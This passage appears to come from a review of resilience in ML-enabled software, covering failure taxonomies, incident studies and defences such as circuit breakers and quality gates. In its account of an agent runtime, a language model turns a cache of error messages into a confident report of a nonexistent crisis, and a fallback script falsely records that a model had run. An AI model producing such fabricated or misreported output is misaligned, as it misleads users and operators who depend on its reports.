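The scheme that fits the mismatch best comes from a field without chatbots. Bulusu (2025), in *SoK*, reviews resilience in cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment such as drones, cars and medical devices. He describes each disturbance by three values:

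| Axis | Values |
|---|---|
| Origin | Unintentional, adversarial, control-semantic |
| Layer | Physical process, sensors, estimator, controller, firmware, network |
| Effect | Value corruption, timing perturbation, model mismatch |

False satellite signals that mislead a drone are adversarial, appear at the sensors and corrupt values. "Control-semantic" means that the software's assumptions about the world don't match the world. For example, picking up a heavy load changes a drone's inertia, and a controller tuned for the lighter drone can then make it unstable even though the code has no bug.

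The embedding mismatch has the same structure. Its origin is control-semantic, because two components interpret the same numbers differently, and its effect is model mismatch. Its layer is harder to identify. The closest is the estimator, which turns sensor readings into an estimate of the system's state. Retrieval is loosely similar because it turns a question into useful context.

The three axes give 3 × 6 × 3 = 54 combinations, and a designer can go through them one at a time. Under "model mismatch", the bank's engineers would look for parts of the service that rely on a shared assumption. The query encoder and the index must use the same embedding. The pipeline and the fraud model must define each feature the same way. The threshold step assumes a score of 0.83 means the same thing in this month's model as in last month's. This exercise could have revealed the risk of the embedding mismatch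 before it happened.

Bulusu also places defences on the grid. For example, an estimator that tolerates false readings from a few sensors covers adversarial value corruption at the sensor layer, but not network delays. When he mapped published defences this way, he found several gaps, including machine-learned controllers without stability guarantees and too little recorded evidence to reconstruct failures.

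### Schemes that sort defences

Classifying disturbances is least useful when nobody can identify the disturbance. Another approach starts from what the system has to keep doing. Brtis and colleagues use three levels in their article for the Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge, an online reference work. The top level contains the fundamental objectives of avoiding, withstanding and recovering from adversity. The middle level contains 20 means objectives, such as "monitor", "degrade gracefully" and "repair". The lowest level contains techniques, such as redundancy and anomaly detection.

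The levels separate ends from means. A bank that buys a second retrieval server has added redundancy, but its customers are no better off if both servers load the same bad index. One technique can serve several objectives, and one objective may need several techniques, so the structure is a network rather than a tree with one branch for each problem.

This scheme has no category for the embedding mismatch itself. It does offer a way to plan for one:

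- To avoid the mismatch, the release process can reject an index whose embedding model differs from the query encoder.
- To withstand it, anomaly detection can watch the similarity scores and switch the chatbot to a keyword search, which uses no embeddings. Brtis and colleagues call a second, different means of doing the same job functional redundancy.
- To recover, engineers can restore the old index, which is backward recovery, or move the query encoder to the new model, which is forward recovery because the system reaches a working state it has not been in before.

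The plan is more helpful than a label, but it was easy to write because the disturbance was already known. The scheme alone would not have suggested that disturbance.

ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering — Systems resilience concepts* (2024), a draft international standard, has the same three levels, with 14 means objectives and 44 techniques. Robustness is one of the 14 objectives, alongside others such as damage control, situational awareness and redeployment. The draft classifies adversity by source, predictability and severity, but its drafters doubt that anyone can foresee every adversity or how a complex system will respond. They recommend learning how to restore each capability whatever the cause of its loss. With that preparation, engineers here could have restored an old index on the first day, before they understood why the answers were poor, if somebody had noticed the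 problem.

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a scheme for auditors, similarly separates robustness from resilience. It puts accuracy and consistency in one group and recovery, graceful degradation and continued function in another, on the grounds that performing correctly and failing safely need different audits. The second group is labelled "emerging", so it is more a placeholder for future work than a finished method.

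Moskalenko and colleagues also classify defences. They split the cycle of preparing, absorbing, recovering and adapting into seven phases: forecast, prevention, detection, response, recovery, adaptation and evolution. The separate detection phase is useful because a plan with only the four broader phases could easily give detection too little attention, and in the embedding case most of the harm came from the nine days before anyone noticed.

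Their other headings overlap more. Robustness appears among the ten principles (as adversarial robustness), the ten properties, and the five indicators, while redundancy appears among the principles and the indicators. Someone using the list as a checklist would meet the same idea several times, although a principle can reasonably have an indicator that measures it.

Some schemes arrange defences by technical layer. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes four tiers for language-model services: protection against hardware errors, statistical reliability methods, checks on the meaning of outputs, and automated operations. The first tier would not catch the mismatch, but the third might. In *Trustworthy Edge AI*, Sen and Dasgupta (2026) cover models that run on devices outside the data centre, and their table matches threats to layers and remedies. The table lists only attacks, so it leaves out accidental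 mismatches, although they discuss tolerance of ordinary faults as part of resilience.

### New schemes for ML-enabled software

Two taxonomies from 2026 deal specifically with software built around language models. Pandey and Singh classify failures in gateways, the programs that pass requests from an application to several suppliers of models, along two axes. The first is the layer where the failure starts: network, streaming protocol, conversation state, model behaviour, or governance and cost. They separate layers where the mechanism, the team responsible for the code and the remedy all change together. The second is whether the failure is "loud", meaning standard monitoring detects it, or "silent", meaning every health check passes.

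The second axis describes the embedding mismatch well, since the mismatch is plainly silent. The first axis fits poorly, because the mismatch has nothing to do with the network or the streaming protocol, the conversation history is intact, and the language model handles the documents it receives as usual. Pandey and Singh wrote for gateways, not retrieval, so this is a limit on where their scheme applies, but an engineer using it for a chatbot would still have to force the mismatch into a category.

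They considered a third axis for severity but dropped it, arguing that detectability almost entirely determines how severe a failure becomes. This overstates the role of detectability. Silent failures last longer, but the Cloudflare outage of November 2025 was severe even though it was easy to notice. A bank would want to know how long a failure could remain hidden and how much damage it could do per hour.

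Detectability also depends on the monitoring in place. If the bank adds an alarm for low similarity scores, the same mismatch will trigger it. Pandey and Singh define the term relative to standard monitoring, which keeps the category stable for now, but that standard will change as teams add checks on meaning.

Paul and Nandy cover more of the system. They classify each failure by the component boundary where it starts, using five categories: retrieval, generation, tools, orchestration (the coordination of steps and agents) and integration. Across these categories, they identify 23 failure modes from 150 incidents. They place the embedding mismatch under retrieval, in a mode called index drift.

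This is the most direct match in any of the schemes, but the categories were based partly on this incident, so the match is little evidence of how well the taxonomy would handle a new one. The mode is also broad, because it includes indexes that are only out of date. An engineer would fix an outdated index by rerunning the indexing job, but in the mismatch case that job caused the error, and rerunning it would reproduce the error.

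### What the schemes cover

The next table compares the schemes by the four layers of an ML-enabled system and the four phases of resilience. It also includes a scheme from *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), which classifies how organisations responded to AI incidents in the news.

| Scheme | Technical layers | Phases | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moskalenko and colleagues | Model, data and hardware; little on serving software or suppliers | All four, split into seven | Almost absent |
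| SERC (FAIREST) | Main division is by intent, not layer | Not in the taxonomy; the wider framework covers planning and response | Operators, in the wider framework |
| Brtis and colleagues | Any, but none by name | All four; adaptation is a means, not a fundamental objective | People as one technique among many |
| ISO/IEC draft | Any, but none by name | As in Brtis and colleagues' scheme | People as a technique; notes dependence on support and repair |
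| Bulusu | Physical process to network; no data pipeline or suppliers | No axis for phases | Absent |
| Pandey and Singh | Network, gateway software and links to suppliers; a model row without entries | Detection only | Absent |
| Paul and Nandy | Model, software and data; excludes most supplier outages | Not in the taxonomy; a separate catalogue of defences covers absorption and recovery | Excluded |
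| Popchanovska and colleagues | Broad, with little technical detail | Measures for all four, but no division by phase | Main subject |

Published taxonomies leave out the organisation more often than anything else. Pandey and Singh's "governance and cost" layer covers retry rules, request limits and spending counters in the software, not managers or staff, so its name can hide the omission. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that too few people on call, missing instructions and poor communication interact with technical failures, but they exclude these factors from their scope.

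The gap exists partly because of the evidence researchers choose. Pandey and Singh included a failure only if they could explain its mechanism at the system level, and they took three of their five cases from a public tracker of software bugs. People use such trackers to report broken code and seldom mention that two teams had stopped talking to each other.

For the bank, the missing layer could matter most. Suppose one team runs the indexing job and another runs the query encoder. Someone using a technical taxonomy would record the mismatch as a retrieval failure and might add a check on model names. The taxonomy would not prompt them to ask why the first team could release the change without telling the second, or whose job it was to read a sample of the chatbot's answers each day. Those weaknesses would remain and might cause a different failure that the new check could not catch.

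Popchanovska and colleagues focus on the organisation. They started from a taxonomy by MIT researchers that sorts 831 measures from 13 earlier frameworks into 23 subcategories, from board structure to incident response. They then gathered 9,705 news articles about AI incidents and found explicit responses in 6,893 of them. To describe these responses, they added nine subcategories, most of them in four new groups: corrections and restrictions, legal action, financial measures, and avoidance or denial.

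About 40% of the study's labels (9,629 of 23,994) reflect kinds of response that the original scheme did not include, which suggests that taxonomies built only from other publications may miss much of what organisations do. Not all the new groups are defences. Denying a problem, for example, is a common response but does not make a service more resilient. The labels record what organisations did, not whether it worked. The data also come from news coverage, which favours dramatic incidents, so nine days of poor answers from a company's chatbot would probably never have appeared in them.

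UK financial regulation puts responsibility for resilience on the organisation from the start. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) explains that a financial firm must identify the resources behind each important service, including AI systems, decide how much disruption it can tolerate, and test difficult scenarios. The paper warns that a firm that measures only whether a service responded will tend to miss AI failures, because a drifting model keeps responding.

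### Do the categories overlap?

The classes often overlap. Moskalenko and colleagues list deliberate fault injection under faults, but it is also a form of attack. An attacker can use a laser, or read one part of memory over and over, to flip a chosen bit nearby. The distinction matters for defence because an attacker who can watch the model's output may choose the few bits that do most harm. A model that tolerates random bit errors, like those in the CREATE experiments, may therefore still fail. Missing data are also hard to classify. Moskalenko and colleagues discuss them separately from the three main classes, trace them to hardware or software faults, and later list them alongside drift.

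Bulusu calls his three axes orthogonal, meaning that a value on one should not determine a value on another, but "control-semantic" and "model mismatch" nearly always occur together. The origin axis also mixes intent with mechanism. Bulusu classes sensor drift as an unintentional fault and calibration drift as a control-semantic one, although nobody intends either. An attacker could also cause a control-semantic fault by secretly changing a drone's load.

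Paul and Nandy's rule is to classify a failure by where it starts. Yet they report that generation failures often stem from poor retrieval, and one of their generation failure modes is hallucination (invented content) when the retrieved context is noisy. The embedding mismatch also fits that description. If coders followed the rule strictly, many of these cases would move to the retrieval category, changing the shares of both categories.

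Systems engineers disagree even about which level a concept belongs to. Brtis and colleagues treat "disaggregate" and "tolerate" as means objectives, and redeployment and rearchitecting as techniques. The ISO/IEC draft does the reverse. Pandey and Singh concede that their own axes are a practical choice and do not provably divide all failures without overlap.

Overlap between categories does little harm when designers are searching for new disturbances, because someone who sees the mismatch listed under both faults and drift has still found it. It is more serious when people count incidents to decide where to spend money, since an arbitrary coding rule can make one component look worse than another. Overlap can also lead people to choose the wrong remedy, as with drift and retraining.

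### Would independent coders agree?

Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that two coders would get by chance. If *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of cases on which they agree and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share expected by chance, then

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Paul and Nandy report a kappa of 0.84, where 1 means the coders agreed perfectly and 0 means they agreed no more often than chance. If this figure applies to their five main categories, and both coders used each category about as often as the final counts suggest, chance would produce about 20% agreement. The coders would then have agreed on roughly 87% of the 150 incidents and differed on about 19.

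That figure is high, but the coders reached it after two rounds of reconciling their differences, using categories drawn from their own notes. It shows that two people who worked closely together could apply the scheme consistently. Someone with only the written definitions might do worse, especially on cases that fall between retrieval and generation. Paul and Nandy also cite a kappa of 0.88 for MAST, a 2025 taxonomy of failures among cooperating AI agents, so good agreement on this kind of material seems possible.

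The other schemes have less evidence to support them. Bulusu wrote his review alone and refined its axes using the papers he was classifying. Brtis and colleagues drew their objectives and techniques from earlier publications and a working group's judgement. Pandey and Singh classified only five failures, which is too few to test their scheme meaningfully.

Agreement between coders is also a limited measure of a taxonomy's quality. Two coders would probably find it easier to separate accidents from attacks than to choose among 23 failure modes, but the easier division is less useful to an engineer trying to find a fault.

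### Does using a taxonomy improve a design?

None of these works shows that it does. The closest evidence comes from Paul and Nandy, who created one artificial fault for each of their 23 failure modes and measured how well several defences worked in a test system. The defences helped, but the experiment compared the system with and without them, and an experienced engineer might have chosen the same defences without the taxonomy. Because the faults came from the taxonomy, the test also could not reveal disturbances the taxonomy had missed.

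The Virginia Tech team tried FAIREST in a simulation of several agents crossing a minefield with reduced visibility. Agents using the strategy developed with the framework hit fewer mines than those using the degraded model. Again, the comparison was with a system that lacked the remedy, not with one designed by another method. The gaps Bulusu identified are better evidence that a grid can draw attention to something overlooked, but they are gaps in the research literature. He did not test whether a designer who knew of them would build a safer drone.

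Pandey and Singh left their model-behaviour row empty because they found no failure that met their standards of evidence. They conclude that such failures are hard to document. The gap may also reflect where they looked, since they required a traceable error in a gateway's code, and a change in a supplier's model seldom leaves one.

A direct experiment would not be difficult to set up. Researchers could give comparable teams the same service, let half use a taxonomy, and count how many disturbances each team planned for and how many its design withstood. The disturbances would have to come from people who had not seen the taxonomy, because otherwise the teams using it would know in advance what to plan for.

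## Where do deployed systems fail?

Records of past incidents offer another way to decide which disturbances to plan for. They describe what went wrong in running services, including failures nobody had anticipated. However, they cover only failures that somebody noticed, explained and wrote down, and some kinds of failure are much more likely than others to be recorded.

### 150 incidents in systems with several AI components

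Paul and Nandy built their taxonomy from 150 incidents. They took 97 from the public post-mortems and issue trackers of 12 open-source projects, such as LangChain and LlamaIndex, which developers use to build applications around language models. The other 53 were anonymised reports from companies, collected between January 2024 and December 2025. An incident qualified if the system had at least two interacting AI components, someone had documented the root cause, and the failure had affected users or paged an engineer. Incidents with external causes, such as cloud outages, counted only if the system's design had made the damage worse. Paul and Nandy presented the work in 2026 at AIWILD, a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML.

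| Category | Incidents | Most common failure mode | Incidents in that mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 38 | Index drift or stale embeddings | 16 |
| Generation | 31 | Invented content when the context is noisy | 12 |
| Tools | 29 | Timeouts that spread from one tool | 10 |
| Orchestration | 28 | Endless retries or loops | 9 |
| Integration | 24 | Data-type errors between components | 8 |

Retrieval accounts for the most incidents, but the counts are too even to support a ranking. If all five categories were equally common, a random sample of 150 incidents would still be at least this uneven almost half the time (χ² = 3.5 with four degrees of freedom, *p* ≈ 0.47). The sample also isn't random, because the company reports came from a small number of organisations and the public ones lean toward LangChain and LlamaIndex. These figures are not a good reason for a bank to move money from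 integration to retrieval.

In eight of the ten timeout incidents, one slow tool cut the whole system's throughput by 60–80% within minutes, because the orchestrator held each waiting request open and blocked others. In another incident, a tool returned a malformed reply and the system kept retrying all weekend, which cost $2,400. The retry code did not wait longer after each attempt, and nobody had listed this error as a reason to stop.

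Across the categories, Paul and Nandy also found that in 34% of incidents, a failure grew as it passed from one component to the next. In 51%, the system degraded silently, and people took 4.2 days on average to notice, about 500 times as long as the 12 minutes they took to notice a crash. If people noticed all the other failures as quickly as crashes, silent ones accounted for more than 99% of the time that failures went unnoticed.

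The 51% figure for silent failures may be too low. A third pattern, output in the right format with the wrong meaning, appeared in 22% of incidents, and Paul and Nandy say health checks cannot detect these errors either. Only 11% of incidents showed more than one pattern, so at least half of the wrong-meaning incidents were not counted as silent. Adding them would raise the silent share to at least 62%. The entry rules also lower the figures, because they require a documented cause, which an unnoticed failure does not have, and the longest-running silent failures may still be unnoticed.

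### The re-indexing job

One of the company incidents was the embedding model mismatch used earlier to test the taxonomies. The scheduled job rebuilt the index with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small while queries still used the older text-embedding-ada-002, and users received wrong answers for nine days.

Teams normally upgrade an embedding model more carefully. *When the Bill Falls* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard practice, which is to encode every document again, build a second index beside the old one, validate it, and only then switch traffic. Validation with a few real queries would probably have exposed this mismatch before it reached a user.

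Two models can encode the same text as unrelated vectors. For one pair of models in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), the average cosine similarity between two encodings of the same text was −0.03. A search for each text's counterpart among 8,192 candidates ranked it about 4,169th on average, no better than chance. In the re-indexing case, mean similarity was still 0.41 after the switch, which is oddly high by comparison, and Paul and Nandy do not explain it. Typical scores also differ between embedding models, so the drop from 0.78 is better evidence that something changed than of how much retrieval worsened.

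Every component passed its health checks because the checks covered speed, errors and uptime, and the mismatch affected none of them. The sequence was roughly as follows:

1. The indexing job encoded the documents and finished without an error, so its log recorded a success.
2. The database accepted the new vectors. A vector database can reject vectors of the wrong length, but according to a comparison by Pinecone, a company that sells such a database, both models produce 1,536 numbers per text.
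3. The query encoder had not changed, and it produced the same vectors as the week before.
4. The retriever ranked the documents and returned its usual number of results on time.
5. The language model received documents in the usual format and wrote an answer. The request ended with the code for success.

The fault was a relation between two components, so an engineer who inspected either one alone would have found it in order.

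The paper also describes a similar failure that lasted eleven days, during which every health check again passed. An index rebuild changed how the system normalised its vectors, and about 40% of the top results became irrelevant. The F1 score of the answers, which combines how much of an answer is correct with how much of the correct answer it contains, fell from 0.82 to 0.59.

### Why nobody notices

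Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, gives a formal definition of a failure that the monitoring in place cannot detect. Let *s* be the state of the system, let *M*<sub>1</sub>, …, *M*<sub>n</sub> be the measurements its owners have deployed, and let *D*<sub>i</sub> be the normal range of the *i*-th. Then detectability is

$$\delta(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } M_i(s)\notin D_i \text{ for at least one } i,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

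A failure with δ = 0 lasts until someone adds a measurement, reads the output, or suffers enough harm to complain. Bajaj calls the blindness incidental if another available signal would have revealed the failure, and structural if none would. In the re-indexing case the blindness was incidental, because the similarity scores were available throughout.

Bajaj also counted silent failures and found them in 53% of 36 public incidents. This is close to Paul and Nandy's 51% but only weakly confirms it, because the cases came from sources such as court documents and regulatory filings, where severe failures are more likely to appear. They also include the UK Post Office's Horizon accounting software, which was not a machine-learning system.

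Deployed systems can fail even after extensive testing. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three infrastructure bugs that made its Claude models give worse answers. Starting on 5 August, one bug sent 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change in load balancing on 29 August increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Engineers corrected the routing on 4 September. Because the three bugs overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, users' complaints looked like random variation.

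The company's evaluations missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The model's robustness therefore helped hide a fault in the system around it. A model that tolerates small faults reduces the harm from each one, but it also leaves engineers with less evidence for tracing the cause.

In spring 2026, three changes to the product around the model degraded Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, but did not affect the API that gives developers direct access to the models. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, one change was supposed to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the assistant kept working without the reasoning behind its earlier choices. Human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and internal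 use all missed the bug, which stayed in the product for fifteen days. Fortune (2026) reported that some heavy users had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool unusable for complex engineering.

In another of the three changes, the company deliberately lowered the default amount of reasoning to shorten delays, then reversed the decision after users objected. The change contained no bug, so a technical monitor would have shown the new setting working as intended.

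### Eight weeks in one agent runtime

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) gives the fullest account of how silent failures develop, though it covers only one small system. The system is an agent runtime, the software that keeps an AI agent working continuously by scheduling its jobs, connecting it to models and delivering its output. Wu owns and operates this one, a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs on one Mac and uses models from eight providers. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, it had 22 incidents in which something failed while every automated indicator stayed green. The failures stayed silent for between 13 hours and 60 days.

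Wu classified the incidents by how the error escaped notice:

- A quirk of the operating environment defeated correct code (1 incident, with six smaller events).
- The code relied on an assumption that did not hold in production (4).
- A component swallowed an error, or passed it on without its cause (5).
- The system turned an error into plausible but false content (4).
- Someone skipped an operational step, or a diagnostic tool could not see the fault (8).

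The 60-day silence belongs to the last group. The Mac's security rules blocked scheduled programs from reading an external disk, so backups to it were failing. The same rules blocked the tools meant to diagnose the problem, which returned empty results that the diagnostic software recorded as normal.

The fabrications are the most distinctive group because the user receives a false report instead of none. In one case, a nightly job was summarising about 290 notes in two stages. A malformed character in the scraped text cut a request short, and the receiving software rejected it with an error message. A logging function wrote that message to the same channel as the job's results, so the script stored it as a summary. In the second stage, a language model received a cache full of error messages and an instruction to find signals across topics. It wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent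 crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and the system sent this to the user as a routine digest.

Wu divides the causes of such incidents into a trigger, an amplifier that spreads the error and a concealer that hides it. Here, the trigger was the malformed character and the main amplifier was the shared channel. Sending log messages to a separate channel stopped the whole sequence of failures, whereas repairing only the trigger would have left the system open to the next malformed input.

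Wu says that the model behaved as trained and that the fault was in the polluted context. This seems only partly right. A person asked to summarize a page of error messages would probably have said that the input was broken, and a more capable model might do the same. Either better data handling or a better model could have helped, but better data handling also protects jobs that use weaker models. One of the four fabrications came from a simple fallback script, not a model. When a weekly review failed, the script filled the gap with leftover headings and recorded that the model had run.

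People found about 70% of the silent failures by reading the output and noticing something strange. The system's 4,286 unit tests caught almost none of them, but this is partly true by definition, since an error that a test caught would not have become a silent incident. The same caution applies to Wu's review of the first 15 incidents, which concluded that the existing audit could not have fully prevented any of them. It is more informative that in 12 of the 15, the audit had no check for that kind of problem because nobody had thought of it. With new checks, the audit could stop 13 of the 15 from recurring. Sixty-seven of the old checks had never worked, and for months they had run an empty line of code and passed.

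All of this evidence comes from one system with an unusually attentive operator. Wu classified the incidents with help from Claude, which also co-wrote the post-mortems and drafted the paper, and no independent coder checked the classifications. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about other systems. The causal chains are more likely to occur elsewhere, because they depend on ordinary features such as log files, scheduled jobs and fallback scripts.

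### Failures on users' own machines

Failures look different to people who install a model themselves. In *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied problems that users of three open model families, DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen, had reported on GitHub before late April 2025. They searched 5,302 issues for words such as "error" and "crash", read the 2,176 that matched, and confirmed 705 failures after two rounds of review. Two people labelled each failure independently, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was above 0.92.

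Yu and colleagues attribute 45.7% of the failures to the environment and infrastructure, most often to incompatible versions of software libraries. (Their table lists 320 of 705, which is 45.4%.) Users' configuration mistakes caused about a quarter. Software defects caused 14%, problems with data or model files caused 12%, and the rest had no clear cause.

These shares vary widely by symptom. Crashes made up 61.1% of the reports, and the environment caused slightly more than half of those crashes. In the 239 cases where the program ran but gave wrong output, the environment caused only 29%. Another 17% came from faults in the tokenizer and related text processing, which convert text to and from the units a model reads. A bank that has run its fraud check for a year has already solved most of its installation problems, so the figures for wrong output are more relevant to its planning.

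Failures also shifted from crashes toward wrong output as the models and their tools matured. Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, the share of crashes fell from 81.3% to 61.8%, while the share of wrong output rose from 14.0% to 29.4%. In the Qwen family, wrong output rose from 20.8% to 40.1%. Some of this may come from changes in who uses the models and what they report, but it is also what one would expect if developers fix obvious failures first.

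### How often is the model at fault?

None of these studies can show that models rarely cause failures. Paul and Nandy required at least two interacting AI components and sorted failures by the boundary where they began, so they would have excluded a single model that failed by itself. They also excluded most external outages, which biases the corpus in another way by removing failures that no model could have caused. Yu and colleagues have no main category for a model that learned something badly, and their "software implementation defect" covers bugs in the code that runs the model.

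Each team also found most failures in the part of the system that its sources covered. People who install models report installation problems, and reports from multi-component applications describe problems in the connections between components. Paul and Nandy cite a study of 156 severe incidents in inference services, about 60% of which came from the inference engine.

The effect of such selection can be large. Let *n*<sub>m</sub> and *n*<sub>o</sub> be the true numbers of failures caused by the model and by everything else, and let *r*<sub>m</sub> and *r*<sub>o</sub> be the chances that a failure of each kind ends up in the records. The model's share of the recorded failures is

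$$\frac{n_m r_m}{n_m r_m+n_o r_o}.$$

If model failures and other failures were equally common, but engineers documented 10% of other failures and only 1% of model failures, the model would account for about 9% of documented failures while causing half of all failures. A gap like this is plausible because the owners of a fraud model that is wrong on 5% of payments expect those errors and don't open an incident for each one.

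Counting failures among all runs avoids part of this problem. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 recorded runs of AI agents from seven frameworks and confirmed silent failures in 170 of them (16.5%). But the tasks came from two security-focused datasets rather than deployed services, and a share of runs cannot be compared with Paul and Nandy's share of incidents.

A larger sample would not settle the matter, because the best place to stop a failure is not always where it began. The re-indexing failure began in a scheduled job. If the language model had recognised that the retrieved documents were irrelevant and declined to answer, the index would still have been broken, but users would have seen refusals instead of nine days of wrong answers and would probably have complained much sooner. A team choosing between a better model and better surrounding software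 needs to know how many incidents each would have prevented or shortened, but the people who wrote these incident reports had no reason to record that.

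## How can surrounding software detect and contain a failure?

Researchers can measure how much harm a protection prevents by causing the same failure repeatedly, with and without the protection. Paul and Nandy did this for five design patterns, which are general solutions that engineers adapt to their own systems. All five work in the software around the model, so a team can add them without retraining the model.

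| Pattern | What it receives | Rule | What happens when the rule fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | Results of recent calls to one component | Failures stay below a set number in a set time | Calls stop, and callers get a prepared response |
| Quality gate | Content passing between two components | A quality score reaches a threshold | The gate blocks or flags the content |
| Component isolation | Requests for memory, connections or quota | Each component stays within its own allowance | Only that component slows down or gets a refusal |
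| Semantic validator | A value or answer, with its context | The content makes sense for the task | The validator rejects or flags it |
| Typed interface | A message from one component to another | Every field has the declared type and format | The receiver gets an error instead of the message |

### Circuit breakers

When a component stops responding, the programs that call it hold memory and connections that other work needs while they wait. A circuit breaker ends the wait by blocking calls that will probably fail. The sketch below uses Paul and Nandy's settings of five failures in 30 seconds and a 30-second cool-down.

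```
state = CLOSED
failure_times = []

function guarded_call(request):
    if state == OPEN:
        if now() - opened_at < 30 seconds:
            return prepared_response(request)
        state = HALF_OPEN

    answer = component(request)
    failed = is_error(answer) or too_slow(answer)
             or quality(answer) < minimum

    if failed:
        add now() to failure_times
        remove entries older than 30 seconds
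        if state == HALF_OPEN or length(failure_times) >= 5:
            state = OPEN
            opened_at = now()
        return prepared_response(request)

    if state == HALF_OPEN:
        state = CLOSED
        failure_times = []
    return answer
```

As with an electrical breaker, a closed breaker lets calls through and an open one blocks them. In the half-open state, which comes from Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern*, a guide for cloud developers, the breaker lets a trial call through after the cool-down. If the call succeeds, normal service resumes, and if it fails, the cool-down starts again. A full implementation would limit the number of simultaneous trial calls and wait for several successes in a row, because a sudden flood of requests can bring down a component that has just recovered. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) describes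 a design that gives each of an agent's tools its own breaker and gradually returns traffic to a repaired tool.

The quality condition in the sketch matters because, as Paul and Nandy point out, most AI failures return a success code. A breaker that counted only errors would have stayed closed through all nine days of the embedding mismatch.

Software can mistake a cut-off answer for a success. Klymenko (2026), in *Consistent LLM Call Handling Across Java Frameworks*, wrote a program that imitates a model supplier and used it to test two popular frameworks, Spring AI and LangChain4j, in 15 failure scenarios. In one, the simulated supplier closed the connection after sending three of an answer's eight pieces. Both frameworks delivered the fragment as a complete answer and recorded a success. Because the call raised no exception, a general-purpose circuit-breaker library, which reacts to exceptions,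 would not have detected the failure.

Klymenko's remedy is a small layer of software at the network connection, where the absence of the end marker can still be detected. The layer can detect that an answer is incomplete, but not that it is wrong. With the layer installed, each framework met his reliability requirements in 90 of 91 cases. With default settings and no layer, LangChain4j met them in 47 of 77 cases and Spring AI in 72 of 77. A high score is expected because he wrote both the requirements and the layer, but truncated answers are a defect regardless of his requirements.

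The one case the layer missed shows why "too slow" is hard to define. Klymenko wanted the layer to give up and try again when a supplier hung for 5 seconds, but also to wait for a healthy answer whose first words took 8.5 seconds to arrive. No single time limit can do both, because a hung supplier and a slow but healthy one look the same until the first words appear.

The rule of five failures in 30 seconds also depends on traffic. At 100 calls a second, a component that fails on 0.2% of calls averages six failures every 30 seconds, enough to open the breaker. At one call every ten seconds, the breaker never opens, even if every call fails. A threshold based on failure rate, with a minimum number of calls, would suit the busy component better, and the quiet one needs a longer window. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) similarly recommends adaptive monitoring for services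 with little traffic, where silent degradation is easy to miss.

Failures are harder to contain when they affect only part of a component. In *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*, Brooker (2022), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, gives the example of a database that stores customers in three parts by the first letter of their names. If the part for A to H is overloaded, a breaker on the whole database can either open and cut off customers whose records are fine, or stay closed and protect nobody. Separate breakers for each part would help, but the calling program would then need information about how the database is divided, which Brooker thinks it usually doesn't have and mostly shouldn't. A breaker on the bank chatbot's retrieval would have the same problem if retrieval failed only for articles in one language.

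### Quality gates

Paul and Nandy put a quality gate between the retriever and the language model. It requires the average cosine similarity between the question and the retrieved documents to exceed 0.62. Another gate checks the facts in the finished answer against those documents. The similarity gate is well suited to detecting the embedding mismatch, because the mean score there fell far below the threshold.

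However, a gate depends on its score, and similarity scores often measure the wrong thing. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a deployed gate that was supposed to raise an alarm when a rewritten instruction changed the original's meaning. It caught none of 56 such changes. The gate raised an alarm only for scores below 0.60, and a rewrite that turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug" scored 0.96. The embeddings responded mainly to wording, which is a poor guide to meaning because a reversal may change a single word and a faithful rewrite can change nearly all of them.

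Frias tested embedding models on small sets of examples from one project. The best models could often tell a reversal from a paraphrase when both shared the same number of words with the original. But real rewrites are not matched this way, and when he put one of the better models into the deployed gate, it did no better than chance on new examples.

Relevance can be just as hard to score. *When Retrieval Hurts* (2026) examined a system that uses similar past cases to help write chest X-ray reports. In 100 test cases, the highest similarity score averaged 0.944 when retrieval led the model to report an unsupported finding and 0.941 when it did not. All the scores were between 0.86 and 0.98, so a threshold of 0.62 would have let every case through. A higher threshold would not have separated good cases from bad ones any better.

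*The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) tested similarity-based detectors with thresholds set to catch about 95% of answers that the source documents did not support. The detectors raised no false alarms when Sinha created the errors by swapping answers between questions. On three collections of errors that language models had made, they wrongly flagged 50%, 88% and 100% of the good answers. GPT-4o-mini, a language model used as a judge, caught 67% of the errors in the hardest collection and wrongly flagged 7% of the good answers. At the same catch rate, similarity-based detection would have wrongly flagged about 78% of the good answers.

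Similarity seems better for detecting a complete breakdown in retrieval than for checking whether a particular answer is right. A judge model that reasons about the content does better on individual answers, but it can fail too. If it comes from the same supplier as the main model, one outage can stop both.

### Choosing a threshold

Suppose the bank's chatbot answers 10,000 questions a day and retrieves unsuitable articles for 200 of them. Let the similarity scores average 0.78 for suitable articles and 0.41 for unsuitable ones, and let both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.10. The averages come from the embedding mismatch, and the other figures are invented. If *F*<sub>g</sub>(τ) and *F*<sub>b</sub>(τ) are the shares of good and bad cases that score below a threshold τ, the gate produces on average

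$$9{,}800\,F_g(\tau)\ \text{false alarms and}\ 200\,\bigl(1-F_b(\tau)\bigr)\ \text{missed failures a day.}$$

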